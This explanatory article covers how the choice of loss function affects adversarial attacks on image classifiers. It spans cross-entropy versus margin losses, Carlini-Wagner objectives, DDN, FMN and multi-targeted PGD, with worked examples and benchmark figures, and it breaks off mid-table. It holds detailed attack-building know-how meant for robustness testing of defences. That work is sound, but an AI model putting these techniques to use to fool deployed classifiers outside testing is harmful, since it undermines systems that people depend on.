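# Designing attack losses that rise with attack success: how untargeted losses waste perturbation budget and how to prevent it

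## What an attack loss is for, and when it misleads

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Image classifiers are the standard case. A classifier might label a photograph "cat", then label it "dog" after each pixel's brightness changes by a few levels, too little for a person to notice. Researchers search for such changes with algorithms called adversarial attacks, mostly to test how well a model or a proposed defence holds up. They usually measure this by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

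Any attack gives only an upper limit on that share, because the attack may miss a harmful change. A weak attack therefore makes a model look safer than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed how common this was. They attacked thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had already withstood an adaptive attack (one designed for the particular defence under test). With existing techniques, they cut the accuracy of every defence substantially below the original claim. In five of the thirteen cases, they traced part of the problem to the attack loss, the number an attack tries to raise, because a higher loss had not reliably meant a better attack.

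### The budget, the logits and one step of an attack

A classifier computes one score per class, called the logit and written z_i for class i, and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), without changing their order. Let x be the original input, y its true class and x′ the altered input. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attack may make, usually a bound ε on a norm of x′ − x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a common dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the standard bound is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

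An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier outputs any class other than y. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class t. Tramèr and colleagues note that every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so papers that propose attacks tend to report targeted results, which are harder to achieve, and papers that propose defences tend to report results against untargeted attacks, which are harder to prevent.

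Most of these attacks are some form of projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens. From a random starting point inside the budget, PGD under the ℓ∞ norm repeats one step:

x_(k+1) = Proj( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )

Here L is the attack loss and α is the step size. The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient and keeps its direction. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and the loss grows as the pixel brightens. Starting from the original image, one step takes the pixel to 102 and three more take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, but the projection, Proj, returns it to 108. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. The formula has no term for attack success, so the loss alone determines where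 the attack uses its perturbation budget.

### Why success needs a stand-in

PGD cannot maximize attack success directly, because success (1 if the classifier errs, 0 if it does not) is flat almost everywhere. A small change to a correctly classified image nearly always leaves the value at 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. At the decision boundary the value jumps, so it has no gradient there. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give this discontinuity as the reason the field replaced the error with a smooth surrogate.

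The surrogate loss only needs to guide the gradient steps. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) describes a general version of PGD in which the surrogate supplies the gradient at each step, while a yes-or-no test for attack success decides whether to keep the new input. The search can stop at the first success, so the attack can use a successful input it finds along the way, even if later steps would have moved away from it.

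Two surrogates dominate. Cross-entropy, familiar from ordinary training, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. In logits:

L_CE = −z_y + log Σ_i e^(z_i)

The untargeted margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

L_margin = max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y

Except at exact ties, the margin is positive when a plain classifier errs and negative when it is correct. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, count this as a practical advantage because the attacker can tell from the sign alone whether the attack has worked. (They minimise their version, so its signs are reversed, and they stop it at −κ, where the constant κ sets how far past the boundary the attack pushes.) The attacker can compute the margin just as easily from probabilities. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, so the difference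 between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities.

### A failure that outscores a success

In a three-class example with the true class listed first, one altered input gives the probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0), rounded. The classifier is wrong, and cross-entropy is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. Another altered input gives (0.35, 0.33, 0.32). The classifier is barely right, but cross-entropy is higher, at −ln 0.35 = 1.05. An attack that chooses between these two inputs by maximising cross-entropy picks the second, which does not fool the classifier. The log-probability margin has the correct sign for both inputs: ln(0.55/0.45) = +0.20 for the error and ln(0.33/0.35) = −0.06 for the correct answer.

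Rewriting cross-entropy shows where the trouble comes from:

L_CE = log( 1 + Σ_(i≠y) e^(z_i − z_y) )

The sum runs over all wrong classes, but the margin depends only on the highest-scoring one. An attack can therefore raise cross-entropy by slightly increasing the scores of many wrong classes without raising any above the true class. If the margin is m and there are K classes, the sum lies between e^m and (K − 1)e^m. At the decision boundary, where m = 0, cross-entropy can be anywhere from log 2 to log K.

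Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) derive the same two limits in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*: correct outputs can have a cross-entropy of almost log K, while errors have a cross-entropy of at least log 2. For three classes, the ambiguous band between these limits runs from 0.69 to 1.10, and both inputs above fall inside it. The upper limit rises to 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes the band vanishes, and cross-entropy ranks outputs exactly as the margin does. Robey and colleagues compare a correct output, spread almost evenly over K classes with the true class slightly ahead, to an error in which the wrong class narrowly leads the true one and the other classes have almost no probability. As K grows, the cross-entropy of the correct output rises without bound, while that of the error stays near log 2.

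An attack on a single input can have both an error and a correct answer with higher cross-entropy within reach, even when the classifier is linear. Let the input be one number, to which the attack may add any δ between −1 and 1. Let the logits be 0 for the true class, −0.1 − 0.3δ for the second class and −2.5 + 2.4δ for the third. At δ = 0 the classifier is right. At δ = −1 the probabilities are (0.45, 0.55, 0.00), an error with cross-entropy 0.80. At δ = +1 they are (0.39, 0.26, 0.35), a correct answer with cross-entropy 0.95, the highest in the range. An optimiser that finds this maximum returns δ = +1, so the attack is counted as a failure although an error was available. Simple gradient ascent from the unaltered input does find the error, because the gradient of cross-entropy at δ = 0 happens to point towards −1.

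In practice, this flaw in cross-entropy apparently matters little against plain classifiers, which people adopted it to attack. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss do about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some, and Tramèr and colleagues found a typical gap of a few percentage points or less. A likely reason is that a successful attack tends to end deep inside a wrong class, where cross-entropy is well above log K and so outside the ambiguous band.

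### The 2020 principle and the three demands in it

Tramèr and colleagues drew their general lesson about losses from a defence that adds one detector per class to the classifier. They wrote that with a good loss, "increasing the loss always increases the attack success rate"; a loss without this property can waste the perturbation budget on other objectives. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe a faulty loss as one with which an attack may fail even when an all-powerful optimiser finds the loss's maximum. These descriptions imply different requirements, and it helps to separate three.

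The weakest requirement is that maximizing the loss within the budget must produce a successful attack whenever one exists. Cross-entropy fails this requirement, as the one-number classifier shows. The margin meets it for any network, as Robey and colleagues prove. If some allowed input is misclassified, its margin is positive, so the maximum margin is positive too, and the input that attains it is also misclassified. If the maximum is not positive, no allowed perturbation causes an error.

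A stronger requirement is that every success has a higher loss than every failure. This implies the first requirement and also covers inputs below the maximum loss, where real attacks tend to end. For example, a tester might run PGD from ten random starts and keep the result with the highest loss. If a failure can score higher than a success, the tester may discard a successful attack. The margin also meets this requirement, with zero separating successes from failures.

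The third requirement is that when success is a rate or a count, such as the share of a dataset that the classifier gets wrong, the loss should rise with it. Even the margin can fail this requirement when it is averaged over images. Suppose one attack on two images reaches margins of +0.1 and +0.1, and another reaches +5 and −0.1. The first fools the classifier on both images with an average margin of 0.1, while the second fools it on only one but has an average margin of 2.45.

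Le and colleagues compare models rather than attacks. They prove that ranking models by average loss agrees with ranking them by error rate, on every dataset, only if the loss is the yes-or-no error multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset that may depend on the true label. Such a loss has no usable gradient, so a designer who averages a loss over inputs can only approximate the third demand. Often this approximation is unnecessary, because when each image has its own budget, as in the standard test, the attack can maximise the loss separately for each image, and the first demand is enough. The problem returns when many outputs share one budget.

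An attacker needs a loss that is higher for every success than for any failure. The converse, that a higher loss always means more success, is the wrong requirement. Taken strictly, it rules out every loss that an attack could climb, because moving the margin from −3 to −1 raises the loss while the classifier is still right. A constant loss satisfies it trivially, since no value is higher than another, but is useless for an attack. The loss has to vary among failures, or its gradient there would be zero.

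For attacks, a loss is consistent if it meets the first demand and, where success comes in degrees, is higher for more successful attacks. Statistical learning theory uses the word differently, for training losses. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) defines a loss as consistent if, for any sequence of classifiers, driving the average loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum.

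### An inconsistent loss and a loss that is hard to climb

An attack can also fail with a good loss, because the gradient does not lead to the maximum. Both kinds of failure leave robust accuracy high, so they look alike, but they need different fixes. More steps, more restarts or another optimiser can help when the loss is consistent but hard to maximise. They don't fix an inconsistent loss and can make the attack worse, as in the example above, where the perfect optimiser missed an error that the crude one found.

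The k-winners-take-all defence, which Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, shows that a suitable loss can still be hard to maximise. The defence replaces the usual activation function in a network with one that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then switch whole groups of units on or off. This makes the loss jump between many small regions, and the gradient in one region is a poor guide to the loss in the next. The defence's inventors had reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 13.1% for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one trained on adversarial examples. When Tramèr and colleagues ran standard PGD for 400 steps, cross-entropy swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. They then kept cross-entropy and changed only the gradient estimate, averaging it over 20,000 random perturbations around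 the current point. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second.

In another of the thirteen evaluations, a bug made cross-entropy look like an inconsistent loss. The defence's own paper reported that, at one budget, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin. Tramèr and colleagues thought the gap too large, read the code, and found that the PGD step omitted the sign function. Without it, the length of a step depends on the size of the gradient. Where a classifier is confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so the attack barely changed the input. The margin's gradient varies far less in size, so the bug was harder to notice with that loss.

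Maximizing the margin can also leave an attack stuck at a local maximum. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a linear classifier that has a one-dimensional input and three classes. Only one of the two wrong classes can overtake the true one, and only at one end of the allowed range, but the margin rises towards both ends. Gradient ascent that starts in the wrong half finishes at the other end, where the classifier is still right. One random start succeeds half the time and two succeed 75% of the time, but in a more lopsided version two starts succeed only 25% of the time. The loss is consistent in both versions because its maximum is a successful attack, but the attack can still miss that maximum. Their remedy is a multi-targeted attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn.

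### When excess margin costs something

The margin keeps rising after the classifier has misclassified the image. A PGD attack without early stopping will push an image from a margin of +0.1 to +5 if the budget allows. This is harmless against a plain classifier at a fixed budget, because any error within ε counts as a success. A perturbation that uses all of ε counts the same as one that uses half, and the attacker has no other use for the rest.

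That stops being true once success has a second condition. Suppose the attack may move an input up to 1.5 in a plane. Moving it more than 1 to the right fools the classifier, and moving it more than 1 upwards fools a detector that screens inputs for tampering. A diagonal move of 1.5 fools both, since it goes about 1.06 in each direction. An attack that maximises the classifier's margin goes 1.5 to the right and 0 upwards. The last third of that move is wasted perturbation because it raises the loss but uses up distance needed to fool the detector. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the two conditions compete separately at each pixel. Where one requires a brighter pixel and the other a darker one, changing that pixel can help meet only one of them.

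Excess confidence in the wrong class sometimes hurts an attack as well as wasting perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that compares an input's logits with and without added noise, and is more likely to reject the input when the classifier is unusually confident. PGD produced this high confidence because its loss kept rising with confidence. Against another defence, which has one detector per class and doesn't use the classifier's confidence, they let the classifier's term rise only until the chosen wrong class led by a small margin κ, then used the remaining steps to fool the detector.

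## When to stop pushing: minimum-distortion attacks since 2017

A minimum-distortion attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, measured by the norm of x′ − x. Extra confidence in the wrong class wastes perturbation here too, because it makes the change larger than necessary. The attack returns a distance for each test image, and together these distances give robust accuracy at every budget, because the attack succeeds at budget ε on the images whose distance is at most ε. A fixed-budget attack gives robust accuracy only at the budget it was run with. The distance an attack finds may be larger than the true minimum, so an attack that goes further than it needs to makes the model look more robust than it is.

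Tramèr and colleagues write the usual objective for such an attack as L(x′, y) − λ·‖x′ − x‖, which the attack maximises. The constant λ > 0 sets how heavily the objective penalises distortion, and the attack uses binary search to look for the λ that yields the adversarial example closest to x. If L keeps rising after the classifier errs, more distortion can still raise the objective, and the attack moves past the closest adversarial example.

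### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise a loss term f, which they require to be zero or less when the attack has succeeded and above zero otherwise. Success means any wrong class in the first version of the paper and a chosen target class t in the version published in 2017.

Carlini and Wagner proposed seven functions. The published formulas for f₁ and f₅ contain sign errors, so the table below uses the untargeted formulas from the first version of the paper. In the table, p_i are the probabilities, [a]⁺ is the larger of a and 0, and softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a) is a smooth approximation of [a]⁺. The results come from the published comparison, which used targeted attacks with random targets on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Distortion is the mean ℓ2 norm over successful attacks only.

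| Objective | Formula (minimised) | Zero or less exactly at success? | Mean distortion | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | log p_y + 1 | no | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | [p_y − max_(i≠y) p_i]⁺ | yes | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃ | softplus(p_y − max_(i≠y) p_i) − log 2 | yes | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | [p_y − 0.5]⁺ | no | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅ | −log(2 − 2p_y) | no | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | [z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i]⁺ | yes | 3.47 | 100% |
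| f₇ | softplus(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) − log 2 | yes | 3.53 | 100% |

With more than two classes, three of the seven break the condition that Carlini and Wagner set, because they look only at the probability of the true class. The output (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) from the earlier example is correct, yet f₁ is −0.05, f₄ is 0 and f₅ is −0.26. All three count it as a success. The function f₁, which is cross-entropy with its sign reversed and a constant added, also makes the opposite mistake: it gives +0.20 to the error (0.45, 0.55, 0). The other four compare the true class with its strongest rival and cross zero at the decision boundary. (At an exact tie they equal zero, so in practice an attack has to go a hair further.)

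The functions f₂ and f₃ meet the condition but still failed in 56% of cases. Their mean distortions are misleadingly low because they exclude the failures, which are presumably the harder images. The table's figures come from attacks that used a change of variables to keep pixels in range. When the attack used projection instead, f₂ succeeded 74% of the time, but its mean distortion rose to 15.06, against 3.41 for f₆.

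The losses f₂, f₃ and f₄ cause trouble because they use raw probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that a class's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. In one of their measurements, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A weight on f large enough to move the attack at the start is then about a million times too large near the end, where the attack moves too fast and distortion no longer influences its steps. In the terms of the previous section, f₂ and f₃ are consistent but hard to climb.

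Losses on logits avoid the flat start, and so does f₅, because log(1 − p_y) behaves much like a difference between logits when p_y is close to 1. Cross-entropy, in its f₁ form, is flat while the classifier is confidently right and falls without limit as p_y approaches zero. Both versions of the paper call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses. The first version attributes this to the unlimited fall, which leads gradient descent to "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples". The published figures don't fully support that ranking. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with about 25% more distortion than f₆, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ often found no adversarial example.

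Defensive distillation, then a prominent defence, had worked by widening the flat region. It trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a large temperature, then removes the division at test time. With a temperature of 100, the mean ℓ1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The probabilities became so extreme that their gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and earlier attacks' success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack still succeeded on every image. With random targets, it needed more ℓ2 distortion than on ordinary networks, 25% more on MNIST and about 80% more on CIFAR-10, but the changes remained too small to see.

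### What clipping does

For the final attack, Carlini and Wagner chose f₆ in its targeted form and added a constant κ:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) z_i − z_t, −κ )

The outer maximum keeps the loss term from falling below −κ. Once the target class leads every other class by κ, the term's gradient is zero and the attack only reduces the distance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the same behaviour for κ = 0, where the attack minimises the distance directly once it succeeds. Here c multiplies the loss term, whereas λ multiplied the distance, so c plays the role of 1/λ.

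A one-dimensional example shows why the clip matters. Let the margin be 2r − 1 at distortion r, so that the classifier errs once r passes 0.5, and let the attack maximise the margin minus λr. Without a clip, the objective is (2 − λ)r − 1. It rises with r if λ is below 2, so the attack uses the largest distortion allowed, and falls with r if λ is above 2, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. At λ = 2 the objective is the same at every distortion. No λ makes the attack stop at the boundary, and a binary search over λ can only switch between the largest change and none.

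With the margin clipped at zero, the objective rises with slope 2 − λ up to r = 0.5 and then falls with slope −λ, so any λ between 0 and 2 now stops the attack at r = 0.5. If the margin is clipped at κ instead, the attack stops where 2r − 1 = κ, or r = (1 + κ)/2, which is 0.6 for κ = 0.2 and 1 for κ = 1. If the allowed range ends before that point, the attack stops at the end of the range, where it hasn't reached the margin κ but may already have succeeded.

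The example overstates the harm of leaving the loss unclipped in Carlini and Wagner's attack, which penalises the squared distance. With λr² in place of λr, the unclipped attack stops at r = 1/λ. It stops at the boundary, r = 0.5, only if λ is exactly 2, and λ = 1 doubles the distortion. The clipped attack stops at 0.5 for every positive λ up to 2. The clip therefore makes λ easy to choose, but a sufficiently fine search can make up for its absence. Carlini and Wagner searched over c in twenty rounds for every image. That probably explains why f₇, which has no clip but levels off after success, needed under 2% more distortion than f₆.

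Even with a clip, the attack still has to search for c. If c is too small, the attack does not leave the original image. If c is too large, the first steps follow the direction that lowers f fastest, almost regardless of distance, and gradient descent can settle at a point farther away than necessary. The one-dimensional example doesn't show this problem because it has only one direction to move in. For f₆ on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but distortion grew with c. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distortion was within 5% of the best they found for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

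Their attacks found changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier attacks did under the ℓ2 norm and under ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels. Only part of the gain came from the objective. For example, starting gradient descent from several random points near the image lowered the ℓ2 distortion by 12% on average.

The distance term can also stall an attack. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any pixel, so its gradient acts on one pixel at a time. Suppose two pixels have changes of 0.5 and just under 0.5. The penalty reduces only the first, while the loss term may push the second above it. The next step does the reverse, and the attack alternates between the two without getting closer to the original image. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every pixel change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies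 τ by 0.9 and continues, until it can no longer find an adversarial example. The penalty is zero below τ, much as the clipped loss is constant beyond κ, so it does not act on changes that are already small enough.

### Moving the stopping rule out of the loss

In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, the search ran for twenty rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Later methods drop the constant c and instead keep a current radius, which they adjust according to whether the latest input fools the classifier.

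The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) is the simplest of them. It takes a gradient step to get a new perturbation d_k, keeps the direction of d_k and sets its length to the current radius:

x_k = x + ε_k · d_k / ‖d_k‖₂

The next radius is (1 − γ)ε_k if x_k fools the classifier and (1 + γ)ε_k if it does not. In the example with margin 2r − 1, take a starting radius of 1 and γ = 0.05. Thirteen reductions bring the radius to 0.513, which still succeeds. The fourteenth gives 0.488, which fails, and the next increase raises it to 0.512. The attack then keeps crossing the boundary and returns the closest successful example. It leaves the loss unclipped because the loss supplies only a direction, so higher confidence cannot lengthen the perturbation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony et al., 2018) reports distortions comparable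 to those of the best ℓ2 attacks of the time, with far fewer iterations.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Maura Pintor and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It takes a step along the normalised gradient and projects the result into a ball of radius ε_k, so the perturbation can end up inside the ball as well as on its surface. Until the first success, FMN treats the margin as linear and sets the radius by dividing the remaining gap in the margin by the size of the gradient and adding the result to the current distortion. In the example, the gap at the start is 1 and the slope is 2, so the first estimate is 0.5, exactly at the boundary. After the first success, FMN shrinks the radius when the attack succeeds and enlarges it when the attack fails, as DDN does, but by a fraction that decays to zero over the run, so the swings around the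 boundary die out.

A fixed-budget attack can also serve as a minimum-distortion attack when combined with a line search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. The budget then limits the perturbation, so the loss doesn't need a cap.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared all these approaches in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and ran the better ones on four models for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image in total. They ranked the attacks by a score called optimality, which compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget with the curve given by the smallest distance any attack in the benchmark found for each image. An attack that matches the smallest distance on every image scores 100%.

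The optimality score is a ratio of areas above robust-accuracy curves, not a ratio of distances. For example, suppose the best distances for two images are 0.5 and 1.0, and an attack finds 0.6 and 1.0. Its average distance is 0.80 instead of 0.75, which is less than 7% too long. For budgets up to 1, the area above the curve is 0.20 for this attack and 0.25 for the best distances, so the attack's optimality is 80%.

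Under ℓ2, DDN ranked first on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it tied at 92.9% with APGD (PGD with an adaptive step size) combined with a line search over ε, but took 278 seconds compared with APGD's 709. FMN scored 90.8%. Under ℓ∞, the leaders on CIFAR-10 were multi-targeted APGD at 97.6% and plain APGD at 97.5%. Under ℓ0, they were σ-zero, a more recent attack from some of the same researchers, at 98.4% and FMN at 85.3%. So, at least under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, a fixed-budget attack inside a line search does about as well as an attack designed for minimum distortion, although it can take longer.

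Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack was among the weakest on CIFAR-10, with a score of 62.5%. It had to fit its whole search over c into 2,000 passes, a small fraction of what Carlini and Wagner used, so the result is more evidence that the method is inefficient than that the clipped loss is flawed. Nearly all of the best attacks normalised or projected the gradient, which separates step length from gradient size, and none of the top-ranked attacks kept a fixed step size.

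The benchmark results also hint that the choice of loss matters more near the boundary. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while a second implementation scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy and the second a rescaled margin, but they did not test the loss separately. On CIFAR-10, the two implementations did about equally well. This pattern fits the ambiguous band described earlier, which is much wider for a thousand classes than for ten. A minimum-distortion attack has to work close to the boundary, where that band lies, so it can't avoid the band by ending deep inside a wrong class.

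### Keeping any successful step

An attack with a fixed budget should save any misclassified input it finds, as in the version of PGD that Gowal and colleagues describe, because later steps can undo the success. For example, an attack might start at r = 0 and move in steps of 0.25 to increase the margin 0.1 − |r − 0.55|, which peaks inside the allowed range. The second step reaches r = 0.5, where the margin is +0.05 and the classifier errs. The margin is still increasing there, so the third step goes to 0.75, where the margin is −0.10 and the classifier is right again. The fourth step returns to 0.5, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. If the tester checks only the last input, the attack succeeds after 100 steps but fails after 99.

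PGD is prone to such jumps because its steps do not shrink with the gradient. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) show that the gradient of targeted cross-entropy approaches zero once the classifier is confident in the target class. Yet when they ran an iterative sign-gradient attack for 100 steps on ImageNet images, most ended in the target class with an average confidence above 0.9. A clipped loss stops PGD because its gradient becomes exactly zero, and the sign of zero is zero. With an unclipped loss, stopping has to depend on the record of successes instead.

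Saving successful inputs takes almost no extra computation, because the attack already computes the logits at each step. For a minimum-distortion attack, the equivalent is to keep the successful input closest to the original so far. Cinà and colleagues built this into their benchmark because many existing implementations return only the final input.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked shows what this rule can add when an attacker combines it with other improvements. The defence, based on error-correcting codes, gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains a separate network to predict each bit, and outputs the class whose codeword is nearest to the predictions. Its inventors had reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and their curve showed nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure suggested that their attack was missing adversarial examples,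 because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey.

The failure came from the code, which passed the networks' outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax before cross-entropy took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's logit hinge loss, which reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran each of these attacks from five random starts, and accepted a success at any of the 100 steps of a run. These three changes, made together, reduced accuracy to below 5%.

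Neither drop can be attributed to a single change. The first came from repairing the gradients and using a new loss. The second came from three changes, and Tramèr and colleagues don't report separate results for each. Together, these three changes raise the number of candidates per image from one to as many as 4,500, and any one of them could account for most of the second drop.

### When overshoot is worth paying for

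*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, points out that with κ = 0, where the input stops right at the boundary, a slight further change may restore the original answer. Rounding can be such a change. Attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but image files store whole-number brightness levels, and Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were so small that rounding weakened them. They left κ at zero and, where necessary, repaired the rounded image by adjusting one pixel at a time. A small positive κ would instead leave some margin for rounding, but it would make the perturbation larger.

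The usual reason to exceed the minimum distortion is transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another whose gradients are unavailable. The second model's boundary is in a different place. If its margin in the example is 2r − 1.6, it errs only beyond r = 0.8, so an attack that stops at 0.5 on the first model fails on the second, and the attacker needs κ above 0.6 to succeed. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a third review, reports that high-confidence attacks generally need larger perturbations and transfer more often. If the attacker has a fixed budget and no reason to use less of it, such as a detector that reacts to unusual confidence, the simplest choice is to leave the loss unclipped and use all of ε.

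No single value of κ suits every model, because κ is measured in logits, and their scale varies between models. Defensive distillation made the logits about eighty times larger without moving the decision boundary far, so a κ that pushed an adversarial example well past the ordinary network's boundary would push it barely past the distilled network's. The attacker has to choose κ relative to the range of the target model's logits.

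## Which wrong class to aim at: the untargeted margin and multi-targeted attacks

The constant κ controls how far an attack pushes a wrong class past the true one, and the attack also needs a way to select which wrong class to push. With the untargeted margin, each gradient step pushes whichever wrong class currently scores highest. For a plain classifier the margin is consistent, meaning that if any input within the budget is misclassified, the input that maximises the margin is too. But gradient ascent can still follow the highest-scoring wrong class to an input that the classifier labels correctly.

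### A climb that ends at a failure

Call z_t − z_y the lead of class t. It is negative while class t scores below the true class. The following numbers fit the case that Gowal and colleagues described, in which a run on the margin can finish at the wrong end of the range. The attack may change a one-number input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the classifier has two wrong classes:

lead of class 1 = 0.5δ − 1

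lead of class 2 = −2δ − 1

The margin is the larger of the two leads. Class 1 never overtakes the true class, because its lead peaks at −0.5, when δ = 1. Class 2 overtakes the true class once δ falls below −0.5, and its lead reaches +1 at δ = −1. The input is therefore misclassified on a quarter of the allowed range, and that quarter includes the margin's maximum, at δ = −1.

At δ = 0 both leads are −1, and the margin rises in both directions. If the attack starts at a positive δ, class 1 has the larger lead, and the attack climbs to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.5 and the classifier is still right. More steps don't change this outcome. If the attack starts at a negative δ, it climbs to δ = −1 and succeeds. The success rate is therefore 50% with one random start and 75% with two, as mentioned earlier.

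The attack can instead climb each lead in a separate run. The run for class 1 ends at δ = 1 and fails. The run for class 2 ends at δ = −1 from any starting point, because that lead always increases as δ decreases. The two runs take as much compute as two random starts on the margin, and together they always succeed.

The margin does worse when the hopeless class starts ahead of the other wrong class. If the lead of class 2 is instead −2δ − 1.5, class 1 trails the true class by 1 at the original input and class 2 trails it by 1.5. Every run on the margin from that input therefore pushes toward class 1 and fails, even though class 2 is the easier target. Class 2 catches up four times as fast and overtakes the true class at δ = −0.75, whereas class 1 would need δ = 2. Runs from a random start succeed 40% of the time.

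Cross-entropy gives a better first direction here, although it is not a consistent loss. Its gradient is an average over all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities:

∇L_CE = Σ_(i≠y) p_i · ∇(z_i − z_y)

At the original input, class 1 has about 1.65 times the probability of class 2, but class 2's lead is four times as steep as class 1's. Class 2 therefore dominates the sum, and the gradient points towards the error.

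### One run per class

MultiTargeted, proposed by Gowal and colleagues, is ordinary PGD with a loss that targets a different wrong class at each restart. For each target class t, the attack starts from a random allowed input and takes gradient steps to increase z_t − z_y. After each step, it checks whether the classifier errs and keeps any misclassified input. With K classes and N restarts, each wrong class gets about N/(K − 1) restarts.

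A run can succeed even if the classifier doesn't output t. Once z_t exceeds z_y, the true class no longer has the highest score, so the output is wrong.

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best possible attack if the model is linear, the set of allowed inputs is convex, and there are at least K − 1 restarts. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the usual norm bounds do.) The proof uses two facts. First, for any network, the highest margin over the allowed inputs equals the largest value found by maximizing each class's lead separately. Second, in a linear model each lead is a linear function, which has no local maximum below its global one on a convex set, so gradient ascent on a single lead can't get stuck. The margin is the maximum of several linear functions, so it can have lower local maxima where gradient ascent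 gets stuck. Cross-entropy has the same problem.

The proof still holds if the model is linear only within the allowed set. It also assumes that each run has enough steps, of a suitable size, to reach its maximum. It gives no guarantee for a network that is nonlinear within the allowed set, because a single lead can then have several local maxima.

To see how often the ordinary margin fails, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with a one-dimensional input and three classes. They drew weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, set ε to 1, and counted only the cases in which an error was possible. With two random restarts each, PGD found an error in 96.16% of these cases and MultiTargeted found one in all of them. PGD always succeeded when both wrong classes could overtake the true one, but only 92.39% of the time when just one could. These figures imply that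 about half the cases had a single reachable class. With more classes, PGD again did worst when few of them were reachable, which is typical of robust classifiers, the models that testers most want to measure accurately.

### Results on images, and where the margin wins

On images, Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with the best PGD variant they could find by tuning the optimizer, step size and loss. Both attacks in each comparison used the same number of gradient steps. The first two models in the table were trained with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, and the third with a variant called TRADES. The last column counts an image as robust only if it withstood PGD, MultiTargeted and a combination of the two.

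| Model | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy under tuned PGD | Accuracy under MultiTargeted | Accuracy under all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
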